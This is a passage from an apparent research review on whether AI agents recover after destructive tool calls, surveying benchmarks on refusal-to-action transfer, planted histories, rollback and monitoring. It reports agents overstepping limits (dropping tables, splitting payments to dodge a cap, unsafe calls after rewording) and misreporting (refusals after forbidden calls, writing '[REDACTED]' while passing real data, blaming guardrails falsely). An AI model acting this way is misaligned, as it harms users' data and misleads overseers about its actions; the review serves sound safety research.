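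Some limits, though, don't appear in the transcript. If `orders_2025` had no description, step 6 would look like a successful cleanup. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents' side effects, treats "the task was done" and "nothing unauthorized was changed" as separate claims. The message "Table dropped" supports only the first. Training can't help a model detect violations of a limit it has no way to infer.

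The authority argument therefore limits what recovery training could achieve without ruling out transfer at step 7, where the evidence is in the transcript.

### What a good response looks like

A refusal is usually a good way for a model to end a harmful answer, but at step 7 it could mislead the owner. If the agent writes "I can't help with deleting business records" just after dropping `orders_2025`, the owner will reasonably conclude that the records are safe. A test that only counted refusals would score this as a success, so a test of transfer has to check what the model tells the user about the call that already ran.

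Li and Zhao also object that a refusal blocks an entire action, when the safe course is usually to do the task within the user's limits. After a mistake, too, the agent could leave the remaining tables and backups alone, report the loss, and still compress the logs and clear the caches. Halting all work can cause new problems. If an agent takes a website offline to move its database and then deletes the wrong table, the site stays offline until someone finishes the move.

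Whether the agent can also repair the damage depends on the action. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes.

| Class | Examples | What the agent can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file, querying a database | Nothing, because nothing changed |
| Reversible | Creating a file, setting a flag | Undo it exactly |
| Compensable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | Send a correction, cancel for a fee |
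| Irreversible | Settling a payment, deleting unique data without a backup | Tell the user and prevent further loss |

If an irreversible action conflicts with what the user wants, no later step can fully satisfy the user, however capable the model is. This follows directly from the definitions, and it limits what better recovery can achieve.

A later step in a job can make a repairable loss permanent. At step 7, the agent can still copy `orders_2025` back from last night's backup, but not if step 8 deletes that backup. Stopping before step 8 matters partly because the data can still be restored.

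Zhai and colleagues also tested how much an agent should undo. In simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, a user changed the instructions midway so that they contradicted something the agent had already done. One method rolled back to just before the earliest conflicting action that the agent could not exactly undo. Another undid everything possible and started again. A judging model scored the results similarly, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, but the first method discarded 0.78 completed steps per run and the second 11.41. This favours narrow repairs, such as restoring one table instead of the whole database. However, these agents learned from the user's message that something needed to change, whereas the agent at step 7 has to work that out for itself.

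### Actions that can be taken back

Backups and version control already make some deletions easy to reverse. Among the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that indicate whether the user could recover, 31% describe an easy fix, such as restoring a file with the version-control program Git. In another 29%, recovery took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. Git's protection is limited because it covers only selected files inside a project, while 42% of the reports involve harm outside the project. An agent can also delete Git's history, which is stored in an ordinary folder.

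Some researchers have borrowed methods from databases. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS saves checkpoints and has a separate agent that undoes recorded actions. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that undoing outside effects such as payments and deletions is rarer still.

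Staging makes actions most like text by holding back changes until the user approves them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that does this for every change an agent makes. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS avoids the discarding problem because it keeps a record of undone changes, so the user can still see what the agent tried.

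The researchers tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command, such as running a code formatter, had a hidden side effect that deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. The model was the same in both conditions, and nobody told it to look for destructive changes.

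This is some of the more encouraging evidence for step 7, because it shows a model recovering from completed actions without special training. It also suggests that some failures to recover come from uninformative tool results. But the agent with YoloFS had both better information and a way to undo changes, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot.

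In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them as part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new location and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal for a deployment. These cases fit Li and Zhao's argument, since only the user could say whether the change was welcome. Staging still helped, because the user could reject the changes before they took effect.

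Staging can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS can ask the user before allowing access to sensitive files. Staging also doesn't cover changes outside the filesystem YoloFS controls. If an agent sends `DROP TABLE orders_2025` to a database running elsewhere, the table is deleted immediately.

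## Does refusing in words carry over to tool calls?

Most recovery examples teach a model to switch from harmful text to a refusal. These examples are more likely to help at step 7 if a model that refuses in words also refuses to make harmful tool calls. Researchers have studied this simpler kind of transfer far more than recovery itself, by giving tools to models that refuse harmful requests in chat and checking whether the models still refuse.

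### Early tests with agents

In 2024, refusing in words mostly did not carry over to tool calls. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that control a web browser. Models that declined harmful requests as chatbots went ahead with them when given a browser. After people reworded the requests to get around refusals, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks and one running on o1-preview attempted 63. Rewording also weakens refusals in chat, so the browser is not the only cause of those numbers.

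AgentHarm, a benchmark from the same year, gives agents harmful multi-step tasks and scores both whether they refuse and how much of each task they complete. According to *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), the AgentHarm paper found models "surprisingly compliant" and noted that sometimes "a refusal message comes after several tools have been executed".

A late refusal like this is the closest thing to recovery in the early tests. But according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), AgentHarm's scoring software uses a judge model to read the agent's messages, and counts the whole run as a refusal if any one message is a refusal. An agent that runs four tools and then declines therefore gets the same refusal score as one that declines immediately.

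### The same request with and without tools

Later studies compare matched requests. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (ICML 2026) uses 1,040 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a harmful aim, but one states it directly and the other expresses it as a series of tool operations.

| Model | Refused the direct request | Refused the tool version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
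| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

Refusals fell by 10.9 to 40.2 percentage points in the tool versions of the requests, depending on the model. Models complied with more than half of the tool versions for harms such as fraud and discrimination, but still refused most requests for hate speech. Hate speech is recognisable even inside a tool call, whereas a fraud can be split into calls that each look routine, as `DROP TABLE orders_2025` does.

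The two prompts in each pair differ in wording, which could explain part of the drop. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) kept the prompts identical and changed only whether the model had tools. Its simulated bank forbids any single transfer over $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. When asked to move $2,000, a model that had no tools replied that the amount was over the limit, but the same model with tools made two transfers of $1,000.

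They ran 1,500 tests on two open-weight models, with five kinds of request. The table shows how often each model broke the rules or, in the text-only column, gave advice that would break them.

| Request | Llama 3.1 70B, with tools | Mistral 7B, text only | Mistral 7B, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 18% | 57% |
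| Claims an administrator's approval | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Claims an emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The contrast is stark for Llama, which never broke the rules in text but could ignore the limit when making a transfer. It is weaker for Mistral, which did no worse with tools than without them on plain and emergency requests. Oddly, Llama broke the limit far more often on plain requests than in supposed emergencies, and the paper does not explain why. Still, this experiment resembles the disk-space example more than most do, because the user asks for something ordinary and the agent oversteps a limit.

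Comparisons like these can exaggerate the difference if they count every "I can't" as a refusal. A chatbot without tools may decline to send an email because it has no way to send one. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a chat answer as a refusal only if the model objects to the harm, and judges the tool version by whether the model called the relevant tool.

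*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also compares chat with tool use, on 2,304 prompts and five models. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In the worst cases, a model made unsafe tool calls for up to 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

### Refusing and acting in the same run

All of these studies compare separate runs. Cartagena and Teixeira instead built a benchmark called GAP to count single runs in which an agent both refused in words and acted. In February 2026 they tested six models in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure.

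Each field has four or five mock tools, most of which retrieve sensitive records, and seven scenarios in which a user asks for something forbidden. In five of these, the user tries a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's refusals. In the other two, the user simply asks. Two more scenarios contain legitimate requests, as a check on the scoring. The researchers ran every scenario with three system prompts (instructions the model reads before the user's message), with and without naming the tools in the request, and under three levels of monitoring. They repeated each combination three times, which gave 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them with forbidden requests.

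The benchmark defines three outcomes.

- TC-safe: the agent attempted no forbidden tool call.
- T-safe: the agent's final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the records.
- GAP: the run is T-safe but not TC-safe. The agent refused in words and attempted the forbidden call anyway.

A low GAP rate is not necessarily good, since an agent that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero.

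The neutral system prompt instructs the model to use the available tools to help. The safety-reinforced prompt adds instructions to check that an action is authorised before calling any tool, and to explain itself when it can't comply. The tool-encouraging prompt instead instructs the model to call tools first and use them proactively.

| Model | TC-safe: neutral | TC-safe: safety | TC-safe: tools | GAP: neutral | GAP: safety | GAP: tools |
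|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

Safety instructions helped every model, but 219 GAP cases still occurred with the instructions in place, about 5% of the runs with forbidden requests. Almost half of these cases were in the legal scenarios, where talk of privilege and confidentiality tends to prompt a written refusal.

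Claude's high TC-safe rate comes mainly from the 74% of neutral runs in which it used no tools. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was TC-safe only 11% to 24% of the time. These rates are low partly because the benchmark counts any call to a data tool as forbidden in most fields. Still, they suggest that Claude's safety in these tests came from refusing at the outset, which doesn't help once an agent has started.

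For some models, a refusal was weak evidence that the agent had not attempted a forbidden call. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The share for Claude was 7%. With the safety-reinforced prompt, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

### Late recovery or false denial?

Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the forbidden call as simultaneous, but they score only the text of the first message after all tool calls have ended. They don't score a refusal that appears in the same message as a call. In a GAP case, then, the refusal comes after the attempted call. Step 7 has the same order of events, so it matters what these late refusals are.

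Some of the 219 cases may be late recovery. For example, an agent asked for everything on the patients in a drug trial might retrieve the records, see names and diagnoses, and then decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira accept this possibility but consider it less likely for the 167 cases with exactly one forbidden call, because there the model "made one forbidden call and stopped". But late recovery could also produce one forbidden call followed by a stop. A stronger reason to doubt late recovery is that the tool descriptions identified the data as sensitive, so the agent did not need to see the records to find out.

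Other refusals may be false, such as when an agent says "I can't access patient records" just after retrieving them. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while passing real Social Security numbers to a tool.

But in many cases the refusal may be accurate. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial, so an agent that then wrote "I can't access these records" was telling the truth. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 GAP cases across all three system prompts, and only 511 come from the two thirds of runs without blocking, so about half come from the runs with blocking. The software also removed personal data from tool results, which made it easier for a refusal to count as T-safe.

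The runs without blocking give a cleaner estimate. In 4,972 of them, a forbidden call went through, and 511 of these (10%) ended in a refusal that revealed no personal data. Even if all 511 were late recoveries, the agents failed to recover this way in about 90% of the runs where a forbidden call went through.

That 10% could be too low, because the scoring software detects refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot". A separate judge model agreed with the software 97% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements were refusals the software had missed. Phrase matching is a more serious problem for measuring recovery, because an agent that admits what it did may not use any of those phrases. It might write, for example, "I opened these records without checking that you were authorised".

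A late refusal can also give a false reason. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) examines agents that blame a safety rule when a tool has actually failed. They almost never did this with a neutral system prompt, but all four models did it more often when the prompt included an instruction to prioritise privacy and data security. There were only 15 such cases, nine of them involving a tool for fetching medical records. Some of the late refusals under GAP's safety-reinforced prompt might also echo the prompt rather than reflect a judgement about the call.

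A model can also refuse first and then propose an unsafe tool call. In *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (2026), Yu, Carroll and Bentley found that several models wrote refusals that followed the rules but still proposed unsafe tool calls, some of them after the refusal. Blocking the calls did not always stop the models from proposing them. An agent could do the same at step 7.

A late refusal can also achieve more in GAP than in the disk-space example. GAP's tools mostly read data, so an agent that withholds what it has read still partly protects the patients, whereas withholding text cannot restore a deleted table. Because the tools are mock-ups that always return data, the benchmark measures what agents attempt rather than what a real system would let them do.

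### Why words and actions diverge

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mainly shapes the text a model writes, while its choice of tool call depends on partly separate internal processes. They present this as a hypothesis because they only observed the model's behaviour.

*Behavior Beyond Text* partly supports the idea. In four of its five models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly because the model then made no call, rather than a safe one. This suggests that the weak signal is not the whole problem.

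A model can also recognise the danger and act anyway. In one GAP run, Claude identified the user's message as a manipulation attempt in its reasoning and listed what it should not do. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, on the grounds that the access controls would decide whether the user was allowed to have them. A keyword search classified 222 of the 254 unsafe Claude runs without blocking as this kind of failure. The search is crude, and words like "confidentiality" probably inflate the count for legal scenarios, but recovery at step 7 still requires more than recognising a mistake.

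Another possible cause is commitment to a course of action. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) separated the effect of running a tool from the effect of reading its output. Eight open-weight models received the same web pages and harmful requests in three ways, and a judge model scored the models' answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| How the model gets the page | Mean harm score |
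|---|---|
| It fetches the page as part of carrying out the harmful request | 2.66 |
| The page is already in the prompt, with no tool | 2.47 |
| It fetches the page for a harmless request, and the harmful request follows | 2.44 |

The model reads the same page each time, so the page alone can't explain the difference. Answers were most harmful when the model fetched the page to do something harmful, and seven of the eight models did significantly worse in that condition than in the previous one. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias. It could make an agent less likely to stop at step 7, where the next deletion belongs to the same plan as the one before it.

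But the effect is small, about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and it could have another explanation. In the last condition, the harmful request arrives in a new message, so the model answers it at the start of a new turn, which is where models refuse most easily.

The same experiments suggest that a warning in a tool result may not help much. Pages that argued against the harmful behaviour or carried safety warnings still made the models' answers 25% more harmful on average than with no page.

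### Newer models

The gap between refusing in words and refusing in tool calls may be narrowing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes agentic safe-completion tests, which use difficult examples based on real conversations and cover the model's actions as well as its final message. OpenAI reports that Astra is better at recognising harm in agentic requests and avoiding harmful actions.

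In cybersecurity, Astra's safety score was 97.0% in chat, compared with 99.2% and 99.7% on two sets of agentic tasks. The tasks differ, so these scores don't prove that Astra is safer as an agent, but they don't show the large drop seen in earlier models. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to 0.0% for Astra, and the rate of harmful outcomes of any kind fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. In both comparisons, the models ran without the instructions that users' agents normally receive about when to ask for confirmation.

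OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models reports that they went beyond the user's intent in agentic coding more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the rates were low.

Astra's results don't show that safety training on text carries over to actions. OpenAI also trained the model to take care with consequential actions and taught it "what common sense looks like in agentic environments", so some or all of the improvement may come from that training.

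### Training refusals on text alone

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to train a model on text alone and then test its tool calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did this for refusal in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave a tool that fetches a web page to seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each of 296 test requests asked the model to open a page and use it for something harmful, and a matching request asked only for a summary of the same page.

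Before any extra training, most models fetched the page for more than half of the harmful requests. In 33.6% of these cases, the model wrote a refusal in the same turn as the tool call. The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with plain written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the training examples contained a tool call, and none of the harmful ones appeared in the test.

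| Model | Harmful requests: page fetched before training | Harmful requests: page fetched after training | Harmless requests: page fetched after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
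| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, training on written refusals cut harmful tool calls by 20 to 62 percentage points and barely affected harmless ones. This is the best evidence so far that safety training on text can change what an agent does. It also contradicts the strongest reading of the GAP results, which is that safety in text does not transfer to tool calls at all.

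The results for the other four models are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fewer harmless ones. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool, and Qwen produced strings of repeated tool-call tokens, so the training seems to have damaged these three rather than teaching them to refuse. The researchers trained each model only once, with the same settings for all seven. They also compared each model only with its earlier version, not with a copy trained on the harmless examples alone, so the extra training itself may account for some of the change.

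A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that refusing in text and calling tools are linked, but that the link varies between models. The researchers found the direction in which a model's internal state shifts when it refuses in text, then pushed the state in that direction just as the model was deciding whether to fetch the page. Compared with a push in a random direction, this reduced harmful calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 33 in Hermes and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but increased them by 12 in Qwen. The test was uninformative for the other three models.

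The models that responded most to this push, Mistral-Nemo and Hermes, also showed the largest drop in harmful calls after text training. If the pattern holds more widely, recovery examples might also work better in some models than in others. But the training here taught refusal, and the agent was tested before it had done anything. The requests were openly harmful, and a mistaken call only read a page. At step 7, the agent would have to object to its own action rather than to the user's request.

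## What do agents do when a destructive call is already in the transcript?

No published study appears to have trained a model to recover from unsafe text and then tested it just after a destructive call, as at step 7 of the disk-space example. Several studies come close to one part of that test.

### The matched test

A researcher could extend the comparison proposed earlier, between a copy with text recovery examples and a copy without them, by giving both copies the same two sets of inputs.

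- Text openings: a harmful request, with the first words of a harmful answer prefilled. The score R is the share of cases in which the copy breaks off and continues safely.
- Transcripts: an agent's history up to the result of a destructive call. The score S is the share of cases in which the copy stops or flags.

The transfer ratio is the gain on transcripts divided by the gain on text:

transfer ratio = (S with recovery examples − S without) / (R with recovery examples − R without)

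A ratio of 1 would mean the training helped as much after a destructive call as it did with text, and a ratio of 0 would mean it helped only with text. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Score | Without recovery examples | With recovery examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: breaks off harmful text | 45% | 97% | 52 points |
| S: stops or flags after a destructive call | 42% | 50% | 8 points |

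The ratio is 8 / 52, or 0.15, so about a seventh of the benefit would carry over. But an 8-point gain could easily be noise. If each copy reads 200 transcripts, the standard error of the gain is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200) ≈ 0.05

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2 to 18 points. The same data would fit no transfer at all or a ratio of about a third. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8 points, the researcher would need about

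(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.42 × 0.58 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.08² ≈ 600

transcripts per copy. This treats the two groups of results as independent. If both copies read the same transcripts, the researcher can compare them case by case, which usually takes fewer. For example, if the trained copy did better on 14% of the transcripts and worse on 6%, about 240 would be enough.

One run per transcript may not be enough, because an agent can respond differently each time. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured this for agents that read malicious instructions planted in a tool result. They replayed each episode exactly up to that point and then ran the rest several times. If p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys from starting point s, and ȳ is the overall rate of obeying, the share of the variation that the starting point settles is

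V = variance of p(s) / ȳ(1 − ȳ)

V is 1 if each starting point always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if every starting point gives the same odds. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 when it acted without writing out its reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. Two runs of the same task by a reasoning agent disagreed up to 35% of the time. A tester who ran each copy once per transcript could therefore mistake chance for an effect of training on individual cases. Finding out which kinds of transcript the training had helped with would take repeated runs.

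The model may also stop when it would have carried on in real use, because it picks up signs that it did not write the history or that it is being tested. Both copies read the same transcripts, so these two confounds would cancel out if recovery training left them unchanged. But most recovery examples consist of text that someone else wrote, followed by a change of course, so training could teach a model to break specifically with text it did not write. This habit already appeared in the reset-token experiments, and a model that has it could score well on planted transcripts and still carry on after its own mistakes.

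A tester could avoid the problem by waiting for each copy to make a destructive call and freezing the transcript there. But the two copies would then be responding to different mistakes, and good models might make too few such mistakes to study.

### Agents that inherit a harmful history

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to the transcript half of the test. The researchers used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying a model's weights out of a company, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. One model wrote the transcripts, and another sent them back for revision until they looked realistic. The researchers cut each transcript shortly before a further harmful step and had the tested model write the next message as though it had written the earlier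 ones. A judge model then decided whether the new message continued the harmful behavior and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

By the definitions used here, recent models mostly stopped but seldom flagged the harm. About 94% of GPT-5.2's continuations were harmless, compared with 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the harm most often, in about 48% of cases, followed by Haiku 4.5 at 38% and Sonnet 4.5 at 17%, while most models stayed below 10%. Haiku 4.5 therefore left the harmful course without mentioning it in at least 54% of its responses.

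This is encouraging evidence that agents can stop, but the harm was easier to recognise than the harm at step 7. Stealing a model's weights is plainly wrong, whereas dropping a large table during a cleanup looks like progress. The researchers also judged only one new message per transcript, so an agent that paused and then resumed the harmful task two steps later would have passed.

Wang and colleagues cannot say why newer models did better. The newer models might be more inclined to return to safe behaviour or better at recognising harm, but they might also be better at spotting a planted history or a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards who had written the earlier messages, it denied writing them in 88% of cases. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus had written itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own messages.

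Other experiments in the same paper suggest that a model can object to planted text without realising that it is planted. The researchers gave models reasoning or answers that contradicted their usual preferences, such as reasoning in favour of big-budget video games when the model normally preferred independent ones. Across models, detecting the planted text barely correlated with rejecting it (r = 0.08). Opus 4.5 rejected planted reasoning in 87% of cases when the questions concerned ethics or safety, compared with 49% when they concerned games, but its accuracy at telling planted reasoning from its own fell from 67% to 53%, barely above chance. It often treated the planted passage as its own mistake, which is how an agent ought to behave at step 7. However, these were short conversations without tool calls.

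Testers can also make planted histories harder to spot. In one set of coding transcripts, the testing software had inserted hidden formatting tags into messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written the messages. Giving the writer of the planted reasoning five samples of Opus's style cut the detection rate from 34% to 6%. But some models were more likely to identify successful coding transcripts as their own than failed ones, so a destructive mistake might itself make a model deny writing the history.

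In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a slightly earlier moment, when a harmful call is in the transcript but has not yet run. They wrote 20 simulated workplace scenarios. In one condition, the model received a harmful request directly. In another, it inherited a history in which a different agent had accepted the same request, looked into the task and written the harmful call. The user then asked the model only to continue. The table shows how often the model carried out the harmful action.

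| Model | Direct request | Inherited history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 20% | 55% |

On legitimate versions of the tasks, the rate was 0% to 5%. Three of the four models were much more likely to finish a harmful task than to start one. DeepSeek went from safe to harmful in nine scenarios and from harmful to safe in none. The five-point difference for Qwen means little because only three scenarios changed and the researchers ran each condition once.

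These results are far worse than Wang and colleagues', but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. In Wu's study, the models were different and mostly smaller or cheaper, the user had asked for the harm, and the models only had to complete a call that was already written. An agent at step 7 would have to write a new destructive call to continue, which gives it somewhat more opportunity to reconsider.

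Wu and colleagues also shortened the inherited history. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the shortened history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it broke off in the middle of text or reasoning. If a model is more likely to continue a harmful course after a complete call than after an unfinished sentence, recovery examples train it on the easier case, because they break off in the middle of text. But the researchers did not assign the type of ending at random, and only six runs were harmful.

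DeepSeek did no harm in any of its 60 shortened runs, but it also never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. A test that counted every harmless run as a stop would still give it a perfect score.

### Replaying mistakes that agents really made

Researchers who have recordings of real mistakes don't need to plant histories. Trofimov and Novikov studied agents that kept going after their own code failed partway through. They re-ran the recorded code in AppWorld, a set of simulated shopping, email and payment apps, and saved the databases before the failed code, after it and at the end of the run.

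When the sample is weighted to match the full collection of runs, an estimated 25% of continuations (95% interval 16% to 34%) added harm that lasted to the end. Across all 200 sampled episodes, including those with no confirmed change from the failed code, 51 continuations contained a harmful action, and in 49 of these the violation was still there at the end. Three runs by the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b are especially close to the disk-space example, because the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began.

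These agents almost never repaired their own harm. The results are weaker evidence of whether agents stop or flag the harm, because the researchers compared database states. An agent that bought the wrong product, realised this and told the user would still count as leaving a violation. The models were also mostly old, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and only 9 of the 200 episodes came from models released in 2026.

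A recording also lets researchers change one thing about the history and see what happens next. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using a planning task in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal schedule. They froze 319 runs after an agent had saved a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from that point, each time with one of four versions of the history.

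| History | Next entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| With an added note that contains no useful information | 51% |
| With an added note that names the mistake and gives the right entry | 66% |
| Altered so that the agent appears to have saved the right entry | 44% |

The useful note raised the score by 15 points compared with the empty one, so some of the failures came from missing information rather than an inability to fix the entry. Because the note both pointed out the mistake and supplied the answer, the experiment can't separate the effect of noticing the mistake from that of knowing how to fix it. The score also combines results for the next two or three unfinished or incorrect entries, which included the original mistake in 272 of the 319 cases. Even with the useful note, a third of the entries were wrong, perhaps because many agents used up their 24 steps.

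Agents did worse with the edited history than with the unedited one, even though the edited history showed the correct entry. This supports the earlier concern about applying text recovery literally to agents. Removing an error from the transcript without undoing its effects in the world can make an agent's next steps worse than leaving the transcript alone.

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues froze agents just after they had changed a database in AppWorld, and varied both the tool result and whether the change had happened. When it had not, replacing a failure message with a success message lowered the task completion rate from 45% to 28%. Models evidently rely on tool results, so an agent that reads "Table dropped" as progress may well go on to drop `payments_2025`.

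Other benchmarks use similar methods for ordinary failures. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) returns computer-using agents to a chosen point in a failed run and samples five new continuations. *UndoBench* (2026) introduces a single fault into each run, and *AgentFaultBench* (2026) checks the state of an application after a tool fails. These methods could be used to build the matched test, but the benchmarks cover failed tasks and faulty tools, and they measure whether the agent completes its task.

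### Resampling the next step of ordinary work

AI companies have far larger collections of transcripts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test that used OpenAI employees' sessions with coding agents. OpenAI cut these transcripts at fixed points and had both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, continue from each point. This is very close to the procedure the matched test needs, because both models continue from identical histories.

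Letting the models run real commands would have been dangerous, so OpenAI built a simulator that generates the tool results. It has access to the original session and to the code as it stood at the time. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose correctly 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A destructive call in the simulator does no real damage, which solves one of the main practical problems with testing what agents do after such a call.

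A monitoring model then rated the new turns for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. GPT-5.5 showed slightly more misalignment overall, nearly all of it at low severity. The monitor seems reliable for known problems, since it gave a rating of 3 or higher in 97.6% of attempts on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled level 3.

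The low rates do not measure what the models do after a mistake. OpenAI drew the transcripts from everyday use and did not select for destructive calls, so in most of them the models probably had nothing to recover from. OpenAI could adapt the test by searching the same logs for destructive calls and cutting each transcript just after the call.

One of the minor problems is still relevant to step 7. GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own. An agent that makes this error about a user's files may see deleting them as tidying up after itself, and would then have no reason to suspect a mistake. The same card reports that OpenAI trained agents to revert their own changes while protecting the user's.

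### Repair when the agent knows about the harm

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* tests what agents do after the damage has been detected. Its benchmark, BackBench, has 25 harmful starting states on a simulated Linux desktop, each used with a 15-step limit and a 50-step limit, for a total of 50 tasks. In one state, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel instead of a private one. To recover well, the agent should delete the message, check who can still open the file, post it in the right channel and explain the error.

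*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* assumes that a perfect detector has already identified the harm and handed control to a recovery routine. Its benchmark, BackBench, therefore tests whether agents can repair harm, but not whether they notice it, which is the harder part of step 7.

The researchers compared three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The baseline agent tried to fix the problem directly. Each of the other two first wrote ten plans and chose one. The second agent used a general model to compare the plans against written criteria, and the third used a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons of plans. People then watched pairs of complete attempts and picked the better one.

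The results are in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players, where a lead of d points means winning a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The agent with the trained model scored 120 Elo points above the baseline and 45 above the agent with written criteria. At those margins, people would prefer its repair to the baseline's about 67% of the time and to the other agent's about 56%. The paper describes the baseline's repairs as slow, unsafe and poorly matched to what people wanted. But Elo ratings are relative, so they don't show how many of the 50 problems each agent fixed.

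People also disagreed about what a good repair is. When two annotators compared the same pair of written plans, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they chose each plan about equally often, they agreed on roughly 58% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They generally favoured fast, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. The agreement figure comes from the data used to train the small model, not from the final ratings, but it is a good reason to leave repair out of the transfer ratio, since people can agree much more easily on whether an agent stopped dropping tables than on whether it restored `orders_2025` in the best way.

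### After a denied call

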